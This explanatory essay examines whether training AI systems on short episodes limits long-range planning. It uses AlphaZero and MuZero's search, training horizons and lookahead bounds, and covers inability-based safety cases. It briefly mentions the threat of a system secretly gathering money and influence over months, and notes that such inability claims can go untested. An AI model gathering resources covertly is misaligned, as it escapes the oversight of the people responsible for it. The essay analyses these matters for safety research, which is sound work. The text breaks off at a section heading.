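# Run-time search and planning beyond the training horizon

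## Short training episodes as a safety argument, and the objection from game-playing search

In run-time search, an AI system compares possible courses of action when it is used, before taking one. Chess programs have worked this way since the earliest days of computer chess. The strongest game-playing systems of the past decade combine search with learning. A neural network learns from a very large number of games, and a search procedure then uses the network to look ahead from the current position.

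People in AI safety disagree about whether training a system only on short tasks limits how far ahead it can plan. Some argue that such a system won't be able to plan over long periods, which would make it safer. Others reply that AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind, are counterexamples, because they look further ahead during play than parts of their training seem to reach. The dispute uses some terms from reinforcement learning, which are easiest to explain with chess.

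### How a program learns chess by playing itself

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for its actions and adjusts to get more, without being shown the correct action. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned this way, starting from random play with no knowledge of chess except the rules and improving only by playing against itself.

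The state is the situation the program faces at a given moment, which in chess is roughly the position on the board. An action is a legal move. The reward is the score of the game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, and +1 for a win. The program receives it only when the game ends. An episode is one complete training run through a task, over which reward counts, so here an episode is one game.

Because the reward is given at the end of the game, a queen sacrifice on move 20 can earn credit for a checkmate on move 45. Nothing that happens after the game can affect the reward, so a program that trains on each game separately gains nothing by losing one game to mislead its opponent in the next. The training horizon is the longest span over which consequences can affect what training rewards, which here is the length of a game.

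A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability to every action available in each state. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a position from which the program wins 70 games in 100, draws 20 and loses 10 has a value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.6. AlphaZero uses a single neural network for both, which outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the result. The move probabilities, taken before any search, are the policy prior.

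Reward and value can differ greatly. A queen sacrifice brings no immediate reward, but the resulting position may have a value close to 1. A good value function therefore lets a program choose moves for their distant consequences without working through the moves in between, because the value estimate already accounts for those consequences.

How does a program come by such estimates? AlphaZero waits for the end of each game and trains its value estimate towards the actual score. Waiting is less practical when episodes run very long, and many systems use a shortcut that Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, derives from the relation between one state and the next. In a game such as chess, under a fixed way of playing, that relation is simple:

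V(s) = R + γV(s′)

Here V(s) is the value of the current state, R is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In chess γ is 1 and R is zero until the last move, so a position is worth exactly as much as the position it leads to. (The formula leaves aside the change of sides between moves; all values are from one player's point of view.) A learner can use this to correct an estimate by looking only one step ahead:

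V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If the current estimate is 0.2, the estimate one move later is 0.6, and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.24. Over many games, these corrections spread information about a checkmate backwards, one position at a time, from the final position towards the opening.

The general name for the method is bootstrapping, which means building a training target from a few observed rewards plus the current estimate of all later rewards. A training target is the number, or set of probabilities, that training pushes a network to output for a given situation.

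### World models and search

A world model predicts the result of an action. In chess the rules do this perfectly, and AlphaZero uses them. MuZero looks ahead without being given the rules, using a model it learns from experience. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, MuZero learns to predict a few things, including which action is best and how good the last one was. In Plaat's account, a program can use a model to look ahead whether the model was supplied or learned. Without a model, a program can still play directly from its policy or value function, much as a strong human player can move instantly.

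Claude Shannon and Alan Turing described the basic design for looking ahead in chess in the early 1950s. A search function plays out possible lines of play, and an evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops. The evaluation function is necessary because no program can follow every line to the end of the game. With roughly thirty legal moves in a position, two moves by each side produce about 810,000 lines. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this design with an evaluation function written largely by hand.

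AlphaZero also combines an evaluation with a search, but its evaluation comes from a trained network, and its search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines and leaves most others unexplored. Each of the search's many simulations starts from the current position and follows moves down a tree of possibilities, favouring moves that have a high prior probability, have led to good positions so far, or have had few visits. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the network evaluates the position there, and the result updates the statistics of the moves that led to it. After the last simulation, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each candidate.

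AlphaZero also uses search during training. It searches for moves in its practice games, and training then moves the network's policy prior towards the move probabilities that the search produced.

Search depth is how many steps ahead a search looks along one line of play. Search budget is how much computation the search may use, counted in simulations, seconds or (for language models) tokens. Whoever runs the program can raise the budget at any time without retraining the network. A larger budget usually allows greater depth, but the search may also use the extra computation to examine more alternatives near the current position.

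A program that searches fewer positions can outplay a different program that searches more. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, then a champion chess program, examined about 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games the two programs played at one minute a move. The researchers attribute this to AlphaZero's neural network, which concentrated the search on the most promising lines. How far a program can usefully plan therefore depends on what it has learned as well as on how long it searches.

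### Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, they use reinforcement learning with more than one kind of reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) mentions preference rewards, which reflect people's judgements about which of several answers is better, and objectives based on a verifier, an automatic check such as a set of software tests. A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and receives its earlier outputs and their results as input.

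The chess terms apply loosely to an agent that repairs software. Suppose a developer gives an agent a program with a bug and an hour to repair it. The state is roughly the text in front of the agent (the request, the files it has opened and the error messages so far), together with the condition of the computer it is working on. Its actions are the pieces of text it writes, some of which are commands. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The reward does not depend on whether the repair makes the software harder to maintain months later.

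### The argument and the objection

The short-episode argument generalises from that last point. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that led to reward within an episode. If no episode lasts longer than an hour, training never rewards skill at managing what happens next week or next year, so the agent has no occasion to learn to plan over months. It might be excellent at hour-long repairs and still be unable to manage a project with long waits, stages that depend on one another and setbacks that rarely occur within an hour. Many of the scenarios that worry safety researchers, such as a system secretly gathering money and influence, seem to require planning over months.

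This is a claim about ability. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* makes a related proposal, to build powerful systems restricted to short time horizons, but argues for it largely on the basis of what such systems would aim at. An agent's ability to plan and its aims need not extend equally far into the future. It might be able to plan a year ahead but pursue nothing beyond today's task, or it might pursue some distant outcome but plan for it badly.

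The objection is that short training does not cap planning, because game-playing systems plan further when they play than their training targets reach. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, whose world model was trained on runs of only five imagined steps. The finished system could still make good use of Go searches lasting up to a hundred times as long as those in its training. A model that predicts the result of one move can take its own prediction as a new starting point and predict again. Thirty repetitions give a position thirty moves ahead, and the procedure can continue past the length used in training. On this view, how far a system plans depends on computation at run time, which an operator can increase. An agent trained on hour-long tasks might then plan over months by chaining together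 the kind of short predictions it already makes well.

### Why the dispute matters

Developers of advanced AI systems have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on an inability argument, in which the risk is acceptable because the system could not do serious harm even if it tried. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were then relying mainly on inability arguments to rule out catastrophic harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still includes a claim of this type among its standard claims, namely that a system could not cause serious harm however anyone modified or used it.

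An inability argument normally rests on tests. In the procedure described in *Safety Cases* (2024), a red team takes the attacker's role and works out how a system, or someone using it, could cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out these dangerous strategies could also do. Developers fine-tune the system on the tasks, giving it extra training in them, because it may fail at first only because it lacks practice. Failure supports the claim of inability only if it continues after this training.

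The short-episode argument avoids capability tests by inferring inability from how the developer trained the system. This can be legitimate in principle, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* allows that an understanding of the system could, in theory, support an inability argument without such tests. In practice, a developer who relies on the argument may be strongly tempted to skip measuring the ability, because long-range planning is hard to measure. A direct test of three-month planning may take three months, and a shorter proxy needs its own justification. If the developer skips the measurement and the inference is wrong, the system will have a planning ability that nobody has tested for.

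Run-time search makes this worse in one respect, because a larger search budget doesn't change the network's parameters. A developer who had ruled out long-range planning based on the training record would therefore see no reason to test again, even though *Safety Cases* also requires that a system remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment.

Developers could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the idea of keeping tasks short because of a chess program. Short tasks may be a fairly easy way to make useful systems less dangerous, and developers would be giving that up, perhaps for no good reason.

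The simple versions of the argument and the objection leave out details needed to settle the matter. AlphaZero's reward covered whole games, so we need to know in what sense the training of these systems was short. We also need to know what search added when they played, and when more of it stopped helping. Chess also has exact rules, an unambiguous result and as many practice games as a developer can pay for. For a language-model agent, we need to know whether it has anything equivalent to search, and whether it has a world model and a value function good enough for longer planning to help.

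## What is short, and what is not, in the training of AlphaZero and MuZero

MuZero's world model was trained on runs of five imagined steps, which is the main reason to think of its training as short. But the games it learned from were much longer. A practice game of chess could run to 512 moves, and an Atari game could last half an hour. The word "horizon" covers several such spans, which a designer sets separately, and a safety argument that confuses them can go wrong in either direction.

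### Six spans that share one name

Episode length is the number of decisions between the start and the end of a training run.

The discount factor γ determines how quickly later rewards lose weight. A reward k steps after the immediate one counts γᵏ times as much. The weights (1 + γ + γ² + …) add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards matter. This is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and about 333 when γ is 0.997. Rewards beyond that distance still count, since a reward at that distance has a little over a third of its full weight. When γ is 1, as in chess, all rewards keep their full weight until the end of the episode.

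The letter n stands for the number of observed rewards in a bootstrapped target. The one-step correction for chess positions described earlier has n = 1.

Unroll length, written K, is the number of imagined steps over which a learned world model trains. AlphaZero has no unroll length because it uses the exact rules of the game and has no world model to train.

The budget of a lookahead search, meaning the number of simulations it runs, doesn't determine its depth. In *OptionZero*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) changed MuZero so that one simulation could jump along a likely sequence of several actions, which let the search go deeper with the same number of simulations. They tested it on 26 Atari games, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. Ordinary MuZero averaged 923%. Allowing jumps of up to three actions raised the average to 1,054%, but allowing up to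 six gave a slightly lower average of 1,026%.

### AlphaZero learns from the result of the whole game

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues use this one:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game (−1, 0 or 1) and v is the result the network predicted from the position. If the network predicts 0.6 and the player loses, the squared error is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If the player wins, it is 0.16. Over many games, predicting the average result minimizes this error.

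Here π is the set of move probabilities that the search produced, and p is the network's policy prior. The term −πᵀ log p is smallest when the two match. If 600 of 800 simulations went through a knight move, the target for that move is 0.75. The last term, scaled by the constant c, discourages large values of the parameters θ and has nothing to do with time.

AlphaZero's value target is the final result of the game, with no bootstrapping. One of the games against Stockfish that Silver and colleagues published ends on White's 117th move with a win for AlphaZero. If this had been a training game, that result would have been the value target for every position, including the one after the first move, with the sign reversed when the losing side was to move. The network would have had to predict from the opening an outcome more than 200 moves away, counting each side's moves separately. A single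 result is a noisy measure of an opening position's value, because a blunder on move 80 can ruin a good start, but much of this noise averages out over the 44 million games of chess that AlphaZero played in training.

Silver and colleagues stopped training games that exceeded a maximum length, which they based on the typical length of a game. They counted these games as draws in chess and shogi, and in Go they scored the board as it stood.

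The policy target covers only the next move, but it comes from a search of 800 simulations, which took about 40 milliseconds per move in chess and 200 in Go. The search compared lines of play, judging positions by estimates of the game's final result. The network learns to predict, without searching, a move that took 800 simulations to find. Each search in later self-play games then starts from a better prediction, so the network accumulates lookahead from earlier searches.

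### MuZero's five imagined steps

MuZero also outputs move probabilities and a value, and it adds the learned world model, which Schrittwieser and colleagues build from three functions:

- The representation function turns the recent past (in Go, the last eight board positions) into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers that summarises the situation.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
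- The prediction function outputs the move probabilities and the value for a hidden state.

MuZero's hidden state does not have to be a picture of the board. DeepMind (2020) explains the choice by analogy: knowing that an umbrella keeps you dry is more useful than modeling the pattern of the raindrops.

A training step starts from a position in a stored game. The training program converts the position into a hidden state and then feeds in the five actions that followed in the real game, one at a time, without showing the model the positions that resulted. At the start and after each imagined step, it compares the model's outputs with targets from the corresponding point in the real game. In the equations that accompany the journal version of their paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues write the loss for a position at time t as:

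lₜ = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) + Σₖ₌₀ᴷ lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

The letter k counts imagined steps, and K is 5 in all the experiments. The policy term, lᵖ, compares the move probabilities the model predicts after k imagined steps with those a search produced at that point in the real game. The value term, lᵛ, compares the predicted value with the value target z. The reward term, lʳ, compares the predicted reward with the observed reward u. Its sum begins at k = 1 because the model has not yet imagined an action at k = 0. The loss for board games has no reward term, because the only reward comes at the end.

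K limits how many times in a row the model works from its own output during training, but not how far into the future its predictions refer. In a Go game that lasts 200 moves, a training step that starts at move 60 takes the model through five imagined steps to move 65. All six value targets (one for the start and one for each imagined step) are the result at move 200. The hidden state for move 65, which the model reaches without seeing the board after move 60, therefore has to preserve whatever helps predict a result 135 moves later.

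*MuZero pseudocode*, posted by the GitHub user ipsec, is a copy of the simplified program that DeepMind released with MuZero. For board games, the program sets n to the maximum length of a game, which is 722 moves in Go and 512 in chess and shogi, with the comment "Always use Monte Carlo return". A Monte Carlo return is the sum of the rewards that a program actually received up to the end of the episode.

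### The ten-step target on Atari

Atari games posed a different problem. A game may last up to 108,000 frames, which is 30 minutes of play. MuZero chooses an action on every fourth frame, so a single episode can contain 27,000 decisions. Points may also arrive throughout the game, where chess has only a final result. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore bootstrap, using this value target:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

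The u terms are the rewards the program received after each of the next n decisions, each discounted according to its delay. The last term estimates all later rewards using ν, the value that MuZero's search assigned to the situation n decisions later. On Atari, n is 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.997. Because ν comes from a search, the target includes some imagined lookahead in addition to the ten observed rewards.

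The target uses observed rewards from only ten decisions, or two-thirds of a second of play, but the return it estimates covers a much longer period. Suppose a player earns one point per decision indefinitely. With γ at 0.997, all the future points together are worth about 333. The ten observed rewards account for a little under 10 of these, or 3%, and the other 97% comes from ν.

The discount factor is a better reason than K to call MuZero's training on Atari short. At 60 frames a second, 333 decisions take about 22 seconds. A reward one minute away has about 7% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward five minutes away has about a millionth. So although an episode can last half an hour, training does very little to encourage preparation for anything more than a minute or two ahead, unless that preparation also brings rewards sooner.

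In the Atari set-up, the program that plays the games sends its experience to the training program in sequences of 200 moves, because waiting for the end of a half-hour game would be slow. The network's input covers the last 32 frames. Neither setting is a horizon, because neither ends an episode or stops later rewards from counting.

Schrittwieser and colleagues reduced n to 5 for MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that revisits old games with newer versions of the network. Its median score across the 57 Atari games was 731% of the human level with 200 million frames of experience per game, compared with 431% for the best earlier method at that amount of experience. They changed several settings at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of n, but it does show that strong play in long games is possible with targets containing only five observed rewards.

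The settings for the standard systems compare as follows:

| Span | AlphaZero | MuZero on board games | MuZero on Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest episode | Whole game, up to a maximum length | Whole game, up to 512 moves (chess, shogi) or 722 (Go) | Whole game, up to 108,000 frames (27,000 decisions) |
| Discount factor and its reach | 1; to the end of the game | 1; to the end of the game | 0.997; about 333 decisions |
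| Observed rewards in the value target (n) | All, to the end of the game | All, to the end of the game | 10 |
| Unroll length (K) | None (uses the exact rules) | 5 | 5 |
| Search budget in training | 800 simulations per move | 800 simulations per move | 50 simulations per decision |
| Search depth | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |

The small value of n appears only on Atari, where the episodes are longest. Bootstrapping is what makes such long episodes manageable.

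### A corridor of 20 states

A small example shows why short targets need not produce a short-sighted value function, and when short episodes do. A learner moves through a corridor of 20 states, one state to the right per step. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving state 20 and nothing before that. The discount factor is 0.9. The learner has no choices to make, so it only has to learn the value of each state.

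State 20 is worth 1, because the reward comes immediately. State 19 is worth 0.9, state 18 is worth 0.81, and so on back to state 1, which is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135.

Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the learner replaces each old estimate completely with its one-step target. On the first walk down the corridor, only state 20 changes, to 1. On the second, the learner receives no reward at state 19, so it sets that state's estimate to 0.9 × 1, the discounted estimate for state 20. On the third, state 18 becomes 0.9 × 0.9. The value moves back one state per walk, and after 20 walks state 1 has its correct value of 0.135. No target contained more than one observed reward, and state 1 is almost twice as far from the reward as the discount factor's nominal reach of 10 steps.

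When n is 5, each walk carries the value back five states, so the process takes four walks. If the learner waits for the end and uses the whole return, as AlphaZero does, one walk is enough. The final values are the same in all three cases, so in this corridor n affects only how quickly the learner reaches them.

In a less predictable environment, the choice also affects how reliable the estimates are during learning. A long return is noisy because it depends on everything that happened in one particular run. A short target is less noisy, but it relies on an estimate that may still be badly wrong.

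Now suppose that the designer stops every run after five steps and starts each one from a randomly chosen state, so that the learner still visits the whole corridor. The outcome depends on how the learner treats the stop. If it treats the stop as the end of the task and adds up only the rewards before it, the first 15 states, three-quarters of the corridor, keep a value of 0. The reward takes at least six steps to reach from any of these states, so every run that visits one ends before collecting it.

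One-step targets make this failure slightly less severe. Only the last step of each run lacks an estimate of what follows, and the other steps still use the estimate for the next state. If all starting states are equally likely, the estimate for state 1 settles at about 0.005, which is above zero but a small fraction of the correct 0.135.

The learner can avoid the error by treating the end of a run like any other step. If a run stops at state 8, for example, the learner adds the discounted estimate for state 8 to the target. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends bootstrapping in this way when a run stops because of a time limit and not because the task has ended. The learner then gets the correct values for the corridor, including 0.135 for state 1, even though no run lasts longer than five steps, so the training horizon is longer than any single run.

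Sometimes a time limit is part of the task. If only rewards within five steps count, a learner at state 1 with five steps left is right to expect no reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* argues that in such cases the learner should receive the remaining time as part of its input, so it can tell an early visit to a state from a late one.

The corridor example therefore supports the short-episode argument only with a qualification. Short runs limit the value function if the learner assigns no value to anything after a run ends. If the learner bootstraps past the end, we can infer much less from the length of a run about how far ahead its values reach. Anyone relying on short runs as a safety measure has to check which of these the training program does, because it can't be determined from the length of the tasks.

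The starting states also matter. If every five-step run began at state 1, the learner would never get past state 6 or reach the reward, however it treated the stop. Bootstrapping can pass a reward's value backwards only after the learner has found the reward, and long episodes don't guarantee that it will. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to complete a long and exact sequence of moves before scoring at all. MuZero scored 0 in the standard test, compared with 4,753 for a human. Its episodes were easily long enough to contain the necessary moves, so the most likely explanation is that it almost never found the first reward by chance during training.

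The program that ipsec reposted adds no estimate after the last stored move of a game, so it treats a game that reaches the maximum length as finished. This is the same error as in the corridor, but it does little damage here. In chess, it amounts to scoring an extremely long game as a draw. On Atari, the discount factor limits most of the distortion to the last few hundred of 27,000 decisions.

### Which of these spans the finished systems exceed

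AlphaZero and MuZero can search much more per move after training than they did during it. At the speed and time limit of its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero could examine about 4.8 million positions before each move, roughly 6,000 times the 800 simulations per move in its training games. MuZero's searches in Go increased a hundredfold, from about 0.1 seconds to 10 seconds.

MuZero can also search more than five imagined steps ahead, the length of its training unroll, and the searches in its self-play games could already do this. In board games, however, the value estimate at the end of such a line comes from a network trained to predict the final result of a game.

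The other time spans are the same at run time as in training. On Atari, the search applies the same discount factor of 0.997 to predicted rewards, so searching for longer doesn't make a distant reward count for more. Episodes don't get longer either. Schrittwieser and colleagues limited Atari test games to 30 minutes, as they did in training, and a match game of Go or chess is the same kind of task as a training game.

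The usual description of these systems as trained on short-horizon targets is therefore partly wrong. It fits the five imagined steps and, with the reservations above, the ten observed rewards on Atari, but not the value targets on board games, which are the results of whole games, or the episodes in any of the three cases. An agent trained on hour-long tasks that then had to manage a months-long project would be exceeding its episode length, which AlphaZero and MuZero never had to do in their published tests.

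## How tree search looks further than the network was trained to

MuZero's network doesn't change during a match, so any extra lookahead has to come from how the search uses the network's predictions. Each simulation adds at most one imagined position to the search tree.

### One simulation, step by step

Schrittwieser and colleagues divide each simulation into three stages, called selection, expansion and backup.

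In the selection stage, the search moves down the tree from the current position. At each position s it follows the action a with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) × [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a from position s, and P(s, a) is the policy prior. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that took a from s, and N(s) is the number that took any action from s.

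The Q term favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula favours moves with a high prior, but this bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, because N(s, a) is in the denominator. If the search keeps passing over a move, the move's score rises slowly with N(s) until the search tries it. The bracket sets the overall weight of the prior and, with MuZero's constants (c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652), rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

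MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. Without this step, the prior would have almost no influence in an Atari game with scores in the hundreds of thousands.

Selection ends when the search reaches an action it has not yet tried from that position. In the expansion stage, the dynamics function predicts the reward and hidden state that follow this action. The prediction function then outputs move probabilities and a value for the new state, which joins the tree as a leaf. MuZero uses this value estimate, whereas older forms of Monte Carlo tree search played random moves from the leaf to the end of the game to see who won.

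The search stores every state it has computed, so each simulation runs the dynamics function at most once. A simulation that goes 20 steps deep needs no more network computation than one that goes two steps deep.

The backup stage carries the result back up the path. If the leaf is l steps from the current position, the new estimate for the position k steps down the path is:

Gₖ = rₖ₊₁ + γrₖ₊₂ + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rₗ + γˡ⁻ᵏvₗ

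The search estimates a position's value by adding the predicted rewards r along the rest of the path to the leaf's value vₗ, all discounted by a factor of γ per step. Suppose a three-step path in an Atari game has a predicted reward of 1 on the second step and 0 on the others, and the leaf has a value of 5. With γ at 0.997, the estimate for the current position is 0.997 × 1 + 0.997³ × 5, or about 5.95.

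The search then includes the new estimate in the average Q of each action on the path and adds one to that action's count. In board games γ is 1 and there are no intermediate rewards, so the search passes the leaf value up the path unchanged, except that a good result for one player counts as a bad one for the other.

### Eight simulations that overturn a bad move

Suppose White can either capture a pawn or make a quiet move that protects the king. The capture allows Black to give checkmate immediately, but the network's initial estimates don't reflect this. It assigns a prior probability of 0.7 to the capture and 0.3 to the quiet move, and it values the position after either move at 0.6 for White, on a scale from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In the position after the capture, however, it assigns nearly all the prior probability to Black's mating move, and it values the position after checkmate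 at 0 for White.

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that every line after the quiet move is worth 0.6, fix the bracketed term at 1.25 and leave out the rescaling. Both scores are zero in the first simulation, so we break the tie by having the search follow the higher prior.

| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of quiet move | Move followed | Result for White | Visits so far (capture, quiet) |
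|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Capture | 0.6 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.38 | Capture | 0 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.53 | Capture | 0 | 3, 0 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.65 | Quiet | 0.6 | 3, 1 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.98 | Quiet | 0.6 | 3, 2 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.88 | Quiet | 0.6 | 3, 3 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.83 | Quiet | 0.6 | 3, 4 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Quiet | 0.6 | 3, 5 |

The first simulation stops at the position after the capture, which looks good. The second goes one move further and finds the mate, which halves the capture's average to 0.3. The third lowers the average to 0.2, and the fourth tries the quiet move for the first time. White plays the quiet move because it finishes with five visits and the capture with three. A search of only five simulations would have chosen the capture.

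The network could already recognise the checkmate once it was on the board, but its initial prediction two moves earlier didn't take the checkmate into account. The search connected the earlier position to the checkmate without changing the network's parameters.

The more confident the network is in a wrong move, the more simulations the search needs to overturn it. If the prior for the capture were 0.99, the search would not try the quiet move until its 104th simulation. Running more simulations can therefore make up for a bad prior.

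AlphaZero's search stops at checkmate and uses the actual result. MuZero's search has no rules for detecting the end of the game, so it can continue past checkmate. MuZero's training includes moves after the game has ended, and the network learns to keep predicting the same result for them.

### Past the fifth imagined step

A search of 800 simulations adds at most 800 positions to its tree. If every chess position had 30 legal moves, an even spread would cover the first level (30 positions) and most of the second (900). The selection rule instead concentrates the simulations on fewer moves. If it visited only three moves in each position, 800 simulations would fill five levels, and if it visited only two, they would fill eight. Real trees are less regular, with a few promising lines running much deeper than the rest.

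Searching deeper takes much more computation as long as the search keeps several alternatives open. With two moves per position, 80,000 simulations fill 15 levels of the tree, and a hundred times as many add only about seven more. Planning depth in these systems does depend on run-time computation, but it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of simulations. A policy prior that rules out more bad moves can add as much depth as a very large increase in computation.

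AlphaZero uses the exact rules of the game to compute each new position, however deep it searches. MuZero has to apply its dynamics function repeatedly to its own output, and the program doesn't limit this to the five steps used in training.

The sixth step nevertheless goes beyond the function's training. In training, the function took as input the starting state and the states after each of the first four imagined steps. It produced the state after the fifth step but never took that state as input.

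There is reason to expect that MuZero's learned function often works beyond the five moves it simulates in training, because those five-move runs start from every part of a game. The hidden state computed from the real board at move 65 is trained to predict the same result and search probabilities as the state reached by simulating five moves from move 60. If the two states are similar enough, the function can continue from the simulated state as it would from the real one. But the training loss compares only the predictions and does not require the hidden states to match. Small differences may also build up over a long line.

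Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the current position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network to give them very low probabilities. The network learns to do this because illegal moves never occur in its training games.

### Why looking further can help when the value function is wrong

Suppose that a player has an exact model and a value function whose estimates are off by at most e in any state. Before every action, the player compares all possible courses of action d steps long. It adds up the discounted rewards along each one and the discounted value estimate at the end, and takes the first action of the best. Compared with perfect play, this player loses at most:

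2γᵈe / (1 − γ)

*How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) sets out the first two of the proof's three steps, using an operation called T. T replaces the value estimate for each state with the highest available total of the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. The rewards are exact and the old estimates are multiplied by γ, so the largest possible error shrinks from e to γe. After d − 1 applications, it is at most γᵈ⁻¹e.

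Second, a d-step lookahead amounts to a one-step lookahead with better estimates. The player looks one step ahead and judges each resulting state by the value function after d − 1 applications of T, which gives the same value as looking d − 1 steps further from that state.

The third step is a standard result on one-step lookahead, which *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) states as a lemma. If the estimates are off by at most ξ, the loss is at most 2γξ/(1 − γ). At each decision the player may overrate the action it takes by γξ and underrate the best one by γξ, so it can lose up to 2γξ. It can make the same mistake at every later decision, so the discounted losses add up to at most 2γξ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γξ/(1 − γ). Substituting γᵈ⁻¹e for ξ gives the bound.

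With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the bound is 1.8 for one step of lookahead, 1.18 for five, about 0.70 for ten and 0.24 for twenty. If the largest reward is 1 per step, perfect play is worth at most 10, so the bound on the loss falls from 18% of that maximum to about 2%. The value function is no more accurate with deeper search, but more of the total comes from rewards that the player has worked out exactly.

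*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, in discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy however large the value error is. This is because the best action in each state beats the next best by some fixed margin, and the discounted error shrinks as the lookahead gets longer, until it is too small to reverse their order.

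The lookahead length needed depends heavily on the discount factor γ. The bound halves about every seven steps when γ is 0.9. With MuZero's Atari setting of 0.997, it takes about 231 steps to halve, which is far deeper than a search of 50 simulations can reach.

### Where the bound stops applying

The bound assumes an exact model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a version for an approximate model, for a player that carries out its whole plan before making another. The effect of the value error still shrinks as the plan gets longer, but the effect of the model error doesn't. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and no predicted probability is off by more than one percentage point at any step. The bound then never falls below 1.8, however far the player looks ahead. One step of lookahead with an exact model and a value error of 0.1 gives the same bound. A real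 system may do much better than this worst case, but more computation can't reduce the model error's part of the bound.

The bound also assumes a full-width search, which compares every possible line. MuZero searches only a small selection of lines, chosen largely by the policy prior. If the best move has a very low prior, the search may not reach it within its budget, and the bound does not cover the resulting error. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the general method they build on, Monte Carlo tree search with upper confidence bounds, converges on optimal play as the number of simulations grows without limit. This result does not establish how close the search gets to optimal play within a given budget.

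Visiting every line isn't necessarily better in practice. The e in the bound is the error in the worst state, and a network's estimates can be very poor for positions that its training games seldom reached. The prior normally keeps the search away from these positions. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that MuZero did far worse with a breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn, than with no search.

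Some proofs show that more search can't worsen the result, but they need strong assumptions. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) proves that the result can't get worse by the search's own objective if the search keeps every path it has found. The proof also requires a deterministic environment and the exact value function of the policy the search starts from.

In board games γ is 1, so the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. An error in the value estimate counts just as much thirty moves ahead as one move ahead. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) gives a related bound for tasks of a fixed length H without discounting. A player that looks h steps ahead loses at most 2Hε/h, where ε is the largest error introduced each time the learner updates a value. In a task of 100 steps with ε at 0.01, the bound falls from 2 for one step of lookahead to 0.2 for ten. But this bound applies when the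 value estimates were learned with the same h-step lookahead, so it doesn't show what happens when the search is lengthened only after training.

In chess and Go, search helps because positions later in a line are often easier to judge. Exchanges are complete, threats have either worked or failed, and some lines reach the end of the game. In the pawn example, the network was wrong about the position after the capture but right about the position one move later. If its estimates had been no better further down the line, a deeper search might not have helped, and might even have done harm, because picking the best of many unreliable estimates tends to select one that is too high.

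A system without the useful estimates of distant positions that MuZero has in Go would therefore get less out of the same search.

### Training the network on the results of search

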